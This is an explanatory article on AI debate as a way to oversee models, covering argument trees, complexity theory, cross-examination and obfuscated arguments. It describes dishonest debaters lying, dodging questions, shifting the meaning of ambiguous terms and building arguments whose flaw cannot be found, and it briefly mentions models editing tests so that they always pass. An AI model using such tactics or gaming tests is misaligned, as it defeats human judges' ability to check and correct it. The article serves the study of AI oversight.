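# Can AI debate settle questions whose full argument is too large to write down?

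## Argument trees and the three costs of a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Two AI models argue for competing answers before a less capable human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model at the other's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

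They started from a limit on ordinary human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done one, and that judgment is enough to train the robot. For harder work, human judgment becomes unreliable. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many small decisions with several plausible options, and unwritten rules such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly, and mistakes in the reward can teach a model the wrong behaviour. In slightly misconfigured programming environments, for example, models often learn to edit the tests so that the tests always pass.

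Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, even the same answer, but the theory is easier to follow if an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends the wrong one.

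*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about a large software change might go. One model writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step that calls a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in production behaves differently. A human can look up the production version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code. After training, the developer can skip the debate and take the first model's answer.

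All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

### The size of an argument

An argument tree consists of a claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on down to human-checkable steps, meaning single steps that the judge can assess correctly without help. If every claim has *q* subclaims and the tree has depth *d*, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves.

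Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater states exactly how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>. The claim splits into two subclaims, one count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. Each half splits in the same way until, after 100 splits, every range holds a single number, which the judge can test for primality. This tree has two subclaims per claim and a depth of 100, so it has 2<sup>100</sup> leaves, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A judge who tested a billion leaves every second would need about 40 trillion years.

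A path from the top of the tree to the bottom has 100 steps. The judge can check that the counts for the two halves add up to the stated total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits it again, and the two continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. By the end, the judge has done 100 small sums and one primality test. In this format, called recursive debate, a debater splits a claim into subclaims and the debate continues on only one of them.

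Trees can be wider than this. Li and colleagues consider a claim that rests on a majority vote among 99 published papers, each needing its own argument. With 99 subclaims per claim, a tree reaches almost the same size (8.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> leaves) at a depth of only 15. A long chain of steps can also be argued as a tree. A debater states the result halfway along the chain, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this turns a chain of a million steps into a tree of depth 20.

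### Length, judging and computation

A debate has at least three costs: how much the debaters write, how much the judge has to read and decide, and how much computation the debaters need to choose good moves.

The first two costs are low in the prime-counting debate. The third is high because the honest debater has to know the exact count for each range that comes up. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes slightly more than 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps for numbers of up to *n* bits, or about 10<sup>15</sup> steps for *n* = 100. Doubling *n* to 200 lengthens the debate from 100 rounds to 200, but increases the computation to about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

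The judge's work can also be small when the debate is long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this work by the number of bits the judge must read. Take a logic circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, about a million. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's 20-bit address, its value and its two input values, which makes 23 bits out of a transcript of more than a million. They also prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge can reach a verdict by reading a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the size of the question. The result limits the judge's reading but not the debaters' effort, because the model gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

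*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts the debaters' work as well as the judge's. Its definition of a debate protocol includes three numbers: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions the judge asks a human. These questions go to a human-judgment oracle, a formal stand-in for asking a human one question and receiving the answer in one step. The debaters may also consult the oracle, but this takes no human time because it represents a model predicting what a person would say. The definition doesn't count the debate's length separately, because a debater's running time already limits how much it can write. The article *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same distinction between efficiency for the AIs and efficiency for the human judge.

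The dispute about very large arguments is almost entirely about the debaters' computation. A path of 100 steps is short and the judge can check where it ends, but the honest debater must know which branch contains the error at each of the 100 forks. If there is a single error and the debater guesses every time, the chance of reaching it is one in 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by putting no limit on the debaters' computation. The problem does arise for a bounded debater, one with limited computation, and in December 2020 researchers described arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

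### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater who defends a correct claim wins whatever the opponent does, and sound if an honest opponent can defeat an incorrect claim whatever its defender does. Soundness alone is not enough, because a protocol that rejected every claim would be sound but would also reject the correct ones.

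When a debate involves chance, its guarantees are probabilities. For example, a correct claim might win at least two times in three, and an incorrect one at most one time in three. If the debaters then repeat the debate 101 times independently and take the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong result falls below one in a thousand.

These definitions depend on how much computation each debater has. The 2023 definition requires the honest debater to win within a stated running time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. In the original definition, the honest debater also had unlimited computation, so completeness meant only that a winning defence exists.

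### Five classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the question, *n*. Polynomial growth is at most a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Exponential growth has *n* in the exponent, as in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. At *n* = 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Doubling *n* multiplies *n*<sup>3</sup> by eight but squares 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Complexity theorists usually treat a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most polynomially.

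Five classes of yes-or-no problems come up in the theory of debate.

- P holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether a given number is prime is one of them.
- NP holds the problems whose yes-answers have a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability: given a logical formula, is there a way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true? Finding such a setting may take very long, but checking one is quick.
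- MA is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and may err with a small probability. Given a long algebraic formula made of additions and multiplications, is there an equivalent one of at most *k* symbols? The proof is the shorter formula. The checker puts random numbers into both and compares the results, since two formulas that differ will rarely agree on numbers drawn from a large enough range.
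- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go on an *n* × *n* board with a limit on the number of turns.
- NEXP holds the problems whose yes-answers have proofs of at most exponential length, checkable in exponential time. Imagine a network of 2<sup>*n*</sup> points, far too many to list, and a short program that reports whether any two of them are linked. Can three colours cover the points so that no linked pair matches? The proof is a list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> colours.

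Each class contains the one before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ MA ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP. A checker that can toss coins doesn't have to use them, so MA contains NP. A machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible proof and every sequence of coin tosses one at a time, reusing the same memory, so PSPACE contains MA. If a machine with polynomial memory stops, it does so within exponential time, so NEXP contains PSPACE.

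Much less is known about where the classes differ. NP is provably smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so P, NP, MA and PSPACE might all be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect P, NP and PSPACE to be different, and many expect MA to equal NP. Any claim that debate loses something by falling back from PSPACE to MA depends on the unproven assumption that those two classes differ.

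### From the theorems to people and neural networks

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and the AI model with a prover, a party that tries to convince a checker that doesn't trust it. They represent training by self-play with the assumption that both provers play perfectly. A judge working alone then corresponds to P, and a judge who checks a proof from one model corresponds to NP. They showed that a debate between two opposed models with polynomially many rounds corresponds to PSPACE. They describe these arguments only as analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE.

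The theory needs two provers because competition between them makes verification possible even when the computation relies on human judgment. Classical results already let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they require a mathematically precise description of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main classical theorems fail once the computation includes questions to a black box, and human judgment is a black box in this sense.

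A theorem of this kind can rule out a design more firmly than it can approve one. If a dishonest debater can beat a judge who never errs, better instructions for human judges will not fix the protocol. Even if the honest debater provably wins against such a judge, the protocol may still fail in practice, because the proof relies on several assumptions that real judges and models may not satisfy.

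Human judges can get even simple steps wrong. They tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood might never lose. Each wrong verdict may also lead to many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debate as a learning process in which the debaters do not know the judge's standard in advance. It constructs problems where the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and some are wrong, the error rate can settle to the rate of wrong labels, but in these debate problems it may never do so.

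Perfect play is a large assumption too. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. Lechner and colleagues point out more generally that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They also construct cases where opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a constant number of mistakes.

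They also doubt that raw computation is the right way to picture an AI's advantage over people. Complexity classes describe the hardest questions of each size, and a physical machine is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), however capable it becomes. When a system such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold appears to do so, they think this is because it has learned something about the cases that nature produces.

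## 2018 to 2020: the hope that a short debate could vouch for an exponentially large argument

Irving and colleagues explain why a debate can be short with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

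A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the weather in February and other places such as Hawaii. The debaters leave all of that out. Each gives only its best reply to the last point, and a debater who abandons its line of argument loses. If the first debater had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", it would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows one path through the argument tree. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, this path is evidence about the whole tree, because a strong debater would have used a better reply if it had one.

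They compare this with the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can list them all. But a novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. If the player who made the move loses although both sides played well, that is evidence against the move. The evidence would be very weak if both players were beginners, but perfect play by both sides would settle who wins from that position.

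For this to work, the judge has to let a debater win by exposing one flawed point, even if it ignores everything else its opponent said. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unnatural, since in competitive debating a side loses marks for leaving some of its opponent's arguments unanswered. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and its opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, a judge may still side with the moving point. Following a single path through the argument then no longer works.

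### Theorem 1 and the formula game

The 2018 paper proves in Theorem 1 that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer if both players play optimally.

The proof is two sentences long and relies on a known fact about games played on logical formulas. Goldberg's lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (2022) describe the game. Two players, named ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"), take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false. ∃ wants the formula to come out true, and ∀ wants it to come out false. Take a formula with two variables that is true when their values differ. If ∀ moves first, ∃ picks the other value, so the statement ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> (*x*<sub>1</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>2</sub>) is true. If ∃ moves first, ∀ copies its choice, so ∃*x*<sub>1</sub> ∀*x*<sub>2</sub> (*x*<sub>1</sub>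 ≠ *x*<sub>2</sub>) is false. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible settings, but a game on it lasts only 300 moves, after which the judge evaluates the formula with the 300 chosen values.

In a debate, the moves are statements, and the judge's test *H* takes the place of the formula. The first debater can force a win on question *q* exactly when

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

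Irving and colleagues use a theorem from Michael Sipser's textbook on computation. It shows that any problem in PSPACE can be written as the question of whether there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which a test accepts. The number of statements and the test's running time are both polynomial. If the judge applies this test, the first debater has a winning strategy when the answer is yes, and the second has one when the answer is no.

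The class of questions a debate can settle depends on the number of statements. One statement is enough for questions in NP. A statement and a reply are enough for Σ<sub>2</sub>P, and each further statement adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The argument that debate can settle all PSPACE questions works only when the number of statements may grow with the size of the question.

The mathematics behind Theorem 1 was 37 years old. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the underlying result in *Alternation* (1981), which described an imaginary computer with two kinds of branch. At an existential branch, the computer accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch, it accepts only if all of them do. They showed that the problems this machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory, and they named winning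 strategies in two-player games as one use for the idea. Irving and colleagues replaced the test with a human judge and the two kinds of branch with two trained models.

PSPACE is also the upper limit for this kind of debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain why in a footnote to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. An ordinary machine can find out who wins by trying every possible statement and backtracking, storing only one transcript at a time. If the judge can read only polynomially many symbols, polynomial memory is enough.

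### Counting the primes up to 16

The prime-counting debate shows how a false total leads to a false claim about a single number. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are seven. With the halving rules described earlier, the debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | True count | Claimed count | How the dishonest debater splits it | Honest debater disputes |
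|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks four sums and then finds that 15 isn't prime, because it is 3 × 5. The dishonest debater could have put its extra prime elsewhere, but couldn't have removed it. It could also have overstated one half by two and understated the other by one, but then both counts would be wrong and the honest debater could challenge either. If the first debater had said six, its opponent would have had no winning move, because the first debater could have given a correct count at every later step.

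Anyone can play the honest side here, because counting the primes between 9 and 16 takes a few seconds. At 200 bits, honest play is intractable. The first count takes roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for it. After 100 of the debate's 200 rounds, the disputed range still holds 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, so testing them one by one is no faster than the first count. A real computer could count the primes only in the last 50 rounds or so, when fewer than about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers are left.

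### Long simulations

The same halving works for a process that runs step by step, such as a physical simulation. If the debaters disagree about the state after 2<sup>100</sup> steps, then in each round one debater gives the state at the midpoint and the other chooses which half to dispute. After 100 rounds, the judge has to compute only one step.

This example also explains why Theorem 1 holds. A machine with polynomial memory is a process with a small state, and if it stops, it does so within exponentially many steps. The debater who supplies a midpoint makes an existential choice ("there is a state halfway that fits"), and the opponent who picks a half makes a universal one ("both halves must be right"). Any computation in PSPACE therefore becomes a debate of polynomial length.

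For the debate to work, the judge must be able to read a whole state of the process, and each state must determine the next. Irving and colleagues discuss what happens when the second condition fails because every step includes random noise. A dishonest debater can then choose the noise. If a simulation tosses a coin at every step, for example, the debater could report heads a thousand times in a row, and the judge, who looks at only one step, would see an ordinary toss.

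In the coin example the opponent could expose the trick by counting heads, but Irving and colleagues do not believe that such a measure always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question would make the process deterministic, so the theorem would apply again, but the debaters would have to predict the exact effect of every random number. They think practical models probably couldn't learn to do this, especially if the process is chaotic. They leave finding a natural debate format for noisy processes as an open problem.

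### An experiment with six pixels

The 2018 paper reports one experiment. Two debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such pictures. The honest debater names the right digit and the dishonest debater names a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels. The judge cannot see the rest of the picture, and after six pixels it decides which of the two digits is more likely.

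The judge named the right digit for 59.4% of the pictures when the pixels were random, and the honest side won 88.9% of the time when debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depended on the dishonest debater naming its digit at the start. In another version, it didn't have to name one, and it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the dishonest debater could wait to see which pixels were revealed and then argue for a wrong digit that fit them. Cross-examination was introduced two years later to address the same difficulty.

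The experiment isn't evidence about very large arguments. The game had six moves, and the debaters played it almost perfectly because they were search programs that could consult the judge's network while choosing their pixels. The rules also stopped them from lying about a pixel.

### Reasons to worry in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues say that Theorem 1 "leaves out many important considerations", including judges who make mistakes and debaters with limited computing power. They raise many more concerns in a section headed "Reasons to worry".

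People may be unable to judge the last step of a debate when they do not understand the words in it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check from its form alone, just as one can accept "all A are B, this is an A, so this is a B" without knowing what A and B are. By calling the lemma the first mistake, the objecting debater has accepted everything before it and can't later move its objection to an earlier page. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden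 flaw.

Many judgments also combine several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows one path. The suggested remedy is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and the other to attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts are simply added together, as with the primes, but Irving and colleagues are not sure it works in general.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified debate in which debaters can only argue by revealing individual features of the world, like single pixels of a picture. If each debater may reveal *N* features and the answer depends on at most *N*, the truth wins, because the honest debater alone can reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on more features than that, the outcome can be far from the truth. For example, if the question is whether a long series of coin tosses contains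 an even number of heads, a judge who has seen every toss but one knows no more about the answer than at the start. Debaters in this model cannot make claims about groups of tosses, such as "the second half contains an odd number of heads". The prime-counting debate is short only because its debaters can make claims of that kind.

The two debaters also have to be about equally capable, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model on both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the whole approach, because it may be unrealistic to assume that the models are equally capable and that at least one is truthful. It looks for methods that need only one model.

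Irving and colleagues raise two further doubts about training. First, playing the debate game well might take more capacity than knowing the answer, which would give developers a reason to prefer models trained without debate. Second, even if perfect play is honest, training will only approximate it, and nobody has shown that nearly perfect debaters are nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument without trying to mislead, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

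The paper also proposes a way to handle questions too large for the permitted length. A debater may answer that the question can't be settled in the time available, but it has to defend this answer like any other. Suppose a debate about a board game has a limit of 100 moves, and one debater says the game will last too long to settle. The two then play, with that debater trying to delay and the other trying to win quickly. If the game is still undecided after 100 moves, the claim of ignorance stands. This keeps an unresolved question from turning into a wrong answer, as long as the debaters play well enough. Irving and colleagues note that developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance all the time, but might not notice if a debater got away with a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

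### Ambiguity and cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role, as Barnes and colleagues describe in their progress report. The questions came mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

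The early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, did not work reliably, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or drew attention to another part of the argument. The team therefore switched to recursive debate, with a few short claims on each side and objections to them. This made questions harder to avoid but also exposed a problem with ambiguous language.

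One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" can mean the space taken up below the waterline by the ice alone, or by the ice and air together. Only the first increases, and only an increase in the second would make water spill. The dishonest debater says it meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, and the ice and air together if the honest debater disputes that the water spills.

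When a term has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one applies. But the debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, too few to go through dozens of possible meanings, and many of the concepts were new to the judge. The judge cannot simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too.

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater, as it is at that moment, each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since then, so it can't choose the meaning that would help most. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless the opponent quotes an answer. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer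 it likes. In the iceberg debate, if the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

In the report's small example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and supports this partly by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, this is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the argument then counts 5 twice, since 5 is also in the range up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can now attack the count, since 7 is the only prime in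 that range.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed substitutes for a copy. In one version, which the team hadn't yet tried, each side has two people, one of whom leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed the meaning of a statement, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question.

The report also describes a possible theoretical problem with training with copies. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they show the same sign. Teammates who choose at random will often show different signs, but if a team shows the same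 sign every round, the other team can beat it. The researchers suspected that such a game has no stable solution, in which case training might never settle down.

Papers from 2023 onwards also use "cross-examination" in a different sense, to mean that a debater points to one step of a transcript its opponent has already written out.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The midpoint debate fails if the judge cannot read a whole state of the simulation. Barnes and colleagues describe this mathematical form of the iceberg problem with a computation of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps whose memory is far too large to fit into the transcript. The debaters can refer to a state only by a short description, which fits many exact states. After two rounds, the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Exponentially many middle states may follow from some possible start state, and exponentially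 many may lead to some possible end state, although none does both. Whichever half the honest debater disputes, the dishonest debater picks a middle state that makes that half correct.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, questions such as "what is bit 40 of the state after step 1,000?" The copies don't know how the debate has gone, so their most common answers form a fixed record of the whole computation. This record is exponentially long and nobody writes it down, but the honest debater can search it by repeatedly choosing a half that contains a mistake, until only one step is left. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of these bits to make the step correct, the honest debater asks the early copies for the same bit and shows that the answers differ.

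The same method works for proofs that someone has to find, which takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In the three-colour problem from the list of complexity classes, a debater might claim that three colours are enough for the network's 2<sup>*n*</sup> points. In an ordinary debate, the opponent could ask for the colours of two linked points, but a dishonest debater who sees both points can always name two different colours. It only has to stay consistent with the few colours it has already given.

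Suppose the opponent asks one copy about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows the other question, so together the copies behave like a list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> colours chosen in advance. If no valid colouring exists, every such list gives some pair of linked points the same colour. The opponent asks for those two colours and shows them to the judge, who confirms the link by running the short program that describes the network. Answering at random does not help a dishonest debater much, because for any given point one of the three colours must come up at least a third of the time, and in ten tries the opponent would miss that colour less than 2% of the time. An honest debater with a valid colouring never gives linked points the same colour, as long as all its copies use the same colouring, for example the first in alphabetical order.

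The step from PSPACE to NEXP closely parallels one in classical complexity theory. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace*, recall that in 1990 PSPACE turned out to equal IP, the class of problems for which a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify the answers of one powerful prover. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP, the corresponding class for two or more provers who cannot communicate, equals NEXP. The reason is similar to the one for debate. Provers who don't know each other's questions have to answer as if from one fixed document, much as suspects questioned in separate rooms have to stick to one story.

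Multi-prover proofs and debates differ in how a mistake is found. In a multi-prover proof, all the provers are on the same side, so the checker must choose the questions. If a colouring of 2<sup>*n*</sup> points has a single bad pair, random questions will almost never hit it. The provers therefore have to put the proof into an algebraic code in which one mistake affects a large share of the entries. A debate doesn't need the code, because the opponent points to the bad pair. But the opponent must know where that pair is among exponentially many, and for this the theory again relies on unlimited computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists two related open questions: whether newer debate protocols could include cross-examination, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

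### What the researchers hoped for

Barnes and Christiano (2020) write in *Debate update* that they expected models to learn "clever representations" of problems that would be exponentially large if spelled out in terms a person could follow, and that they never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. A strong Go program, for example, recognises good moves in positions that have far too many continuations for any computer to list. A model with similar skill in science or engineering might identify the wrong branch of an argument without searching the tree. It could then explain only that branch to the judge, one step at a time.

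On this view, prime counting is a misleading example because no known shortcut makes the honest debater's job feasible. The hope was that debate would work for questions a model can answer efficiently, but in a way people can't follow. If a person could understand every step of some argument for the answer, debate was supposed to reward the right answer even when the whole argument was exponentially large.

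We can learn little from complexity classes about whether this will happen. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares debate with other training proposals by the class each can reach. By its definition, a proposal reaches a class if a polynomial-time human can follow a strategy under which any optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The human may have no way to check the answers and has to know already that the model is optimal. The article's results are also only lower bounds, so a proposal may reach a larger class than the article shows.

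A commenter on the article objected that if PSPACE is larger than P and no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then no machine can play optimally in a debate that decides all of PSPACE. Arguments that optimal debaters are safe would then not apply to any model that anyone could build. Another commenter replied that a result about the ideal case is still worth having, since people trust a learning algorithm more if it is proven to find the best policy with unlimited data and computation, even though nobody will ever run it that way.

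The reply fairly defends studying the ideal case, but it doesn't answer the objection. A proof about optimal play makes debate more credible only if imperfect debaters still find most of the important mistakes. In the prime-counting debate, an honest debater can lose because of a small gap in its abilities. If it can count every range except the largest ones, it doesn't know which half to dispute in the first round, and it cannot go back if it picks a half with a correct count.

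Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues had already seen something similar in a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, led to the wrong answer. That answer would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step of the argument was wrong. The report listed arguments too long or confusing for either debater as the next problem to work on, and by December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had concluded that their original hope was too optimistic.

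## December 2020: arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A dishonest debater could deliberately put its opponent in the position Barnes was in during the debate about the two pipes. Barnes and Christiano described how in their update of 23 December 2020 and called the result an obfuscated argument. This is a large argument for a false claim. It has only a few flaws, and neither debater can find them, although both know the claim is false.

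Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate can be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this problem, in a way that is hard to tell apart from honest play. It therefore looked like a general strategy for dishonest debaters rather than just a difficulty with certain questions.

The strategy can succeed without convincing anyone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a debater in the older protocols loses if it can't identify a flaw in its opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because nobody can use a method whose debates always end in a draw.

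### Knowing the total but not the parts

Barnes and colleagues had already worked through two simplified cases in their report on the 2019 debates. In one, the question is whether any string of bits passes a certain test. The honest debater has an indirect argument that such a string exists but can't find one. The dishonest debater says there is none and splits this claim into two, for example that no string starting with 0 passes and that none starting with 1 does. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but has to guess which. If the strings are 40 bits long and only one passes, the honest debater must guess correctly 40 times in a row to reach it, which happens about once in 1.1 trillion debates.

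The other case resembles the prime-counting debate, but with more realistic debaters. They can count exactly in short ranges, they have an estimate for longer ranges that is right on average, and they happen to know the exact total for the whole range. Suppose the dishonest debater adds 1,000 to that total. It estimates the count in each half and raises both estimates until they add up to the false total, so each half is about 500 too high. The honest debater has the same estimates and can't tell which half is further from the truth. It disputes one at random, and the error of about 500 in the other half is never checked. After ten rounds, the count for the remaining range is too high by about one. After twenty, the expected error is about a thousandth, so by the time the range is short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

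### The experiments on physics questions

Barnes and Christiano continued the physics debates of 2019. The team recruited judges through Positly, an online platform for paid research participants, but the judges made poor judgments, partly because some paid little attention or reasoned badly. The team then wrote a short test of attention and critical reasoning and added a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. To be accepted, people had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

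Some of the puzzles were ambiguous, so the debaters could ask a "question-definer" what a puzzle meant. This person had a judge's knowledge of physics and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

By then the team had also added several rules to recursive debate. One rule made a debater give up a small part of its score each time it chose which claim to pursue next. As Barnes explained on AXRP, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this a few times, reach the mistake and win back the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and finds no mistake. But the rule doesn't help an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument, because it too will keep losing points and probably find nothing.

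Other rules dealt with uncertainty. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team therefore used a scoring rule that gives debaters the best average score for stating the probability they actually believe. Debaters could also give probabilities that depended on whether earlier claims were true. An honest debater who knew that two claims couldn't both be true could give the first a probability of 50%, and the second 0% if the first is true. This expresses the honest debater's position against an obfuscated argument exactly, but it doesn't reveal which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano reported that their rules, including cross-examination, did not solve the problem.

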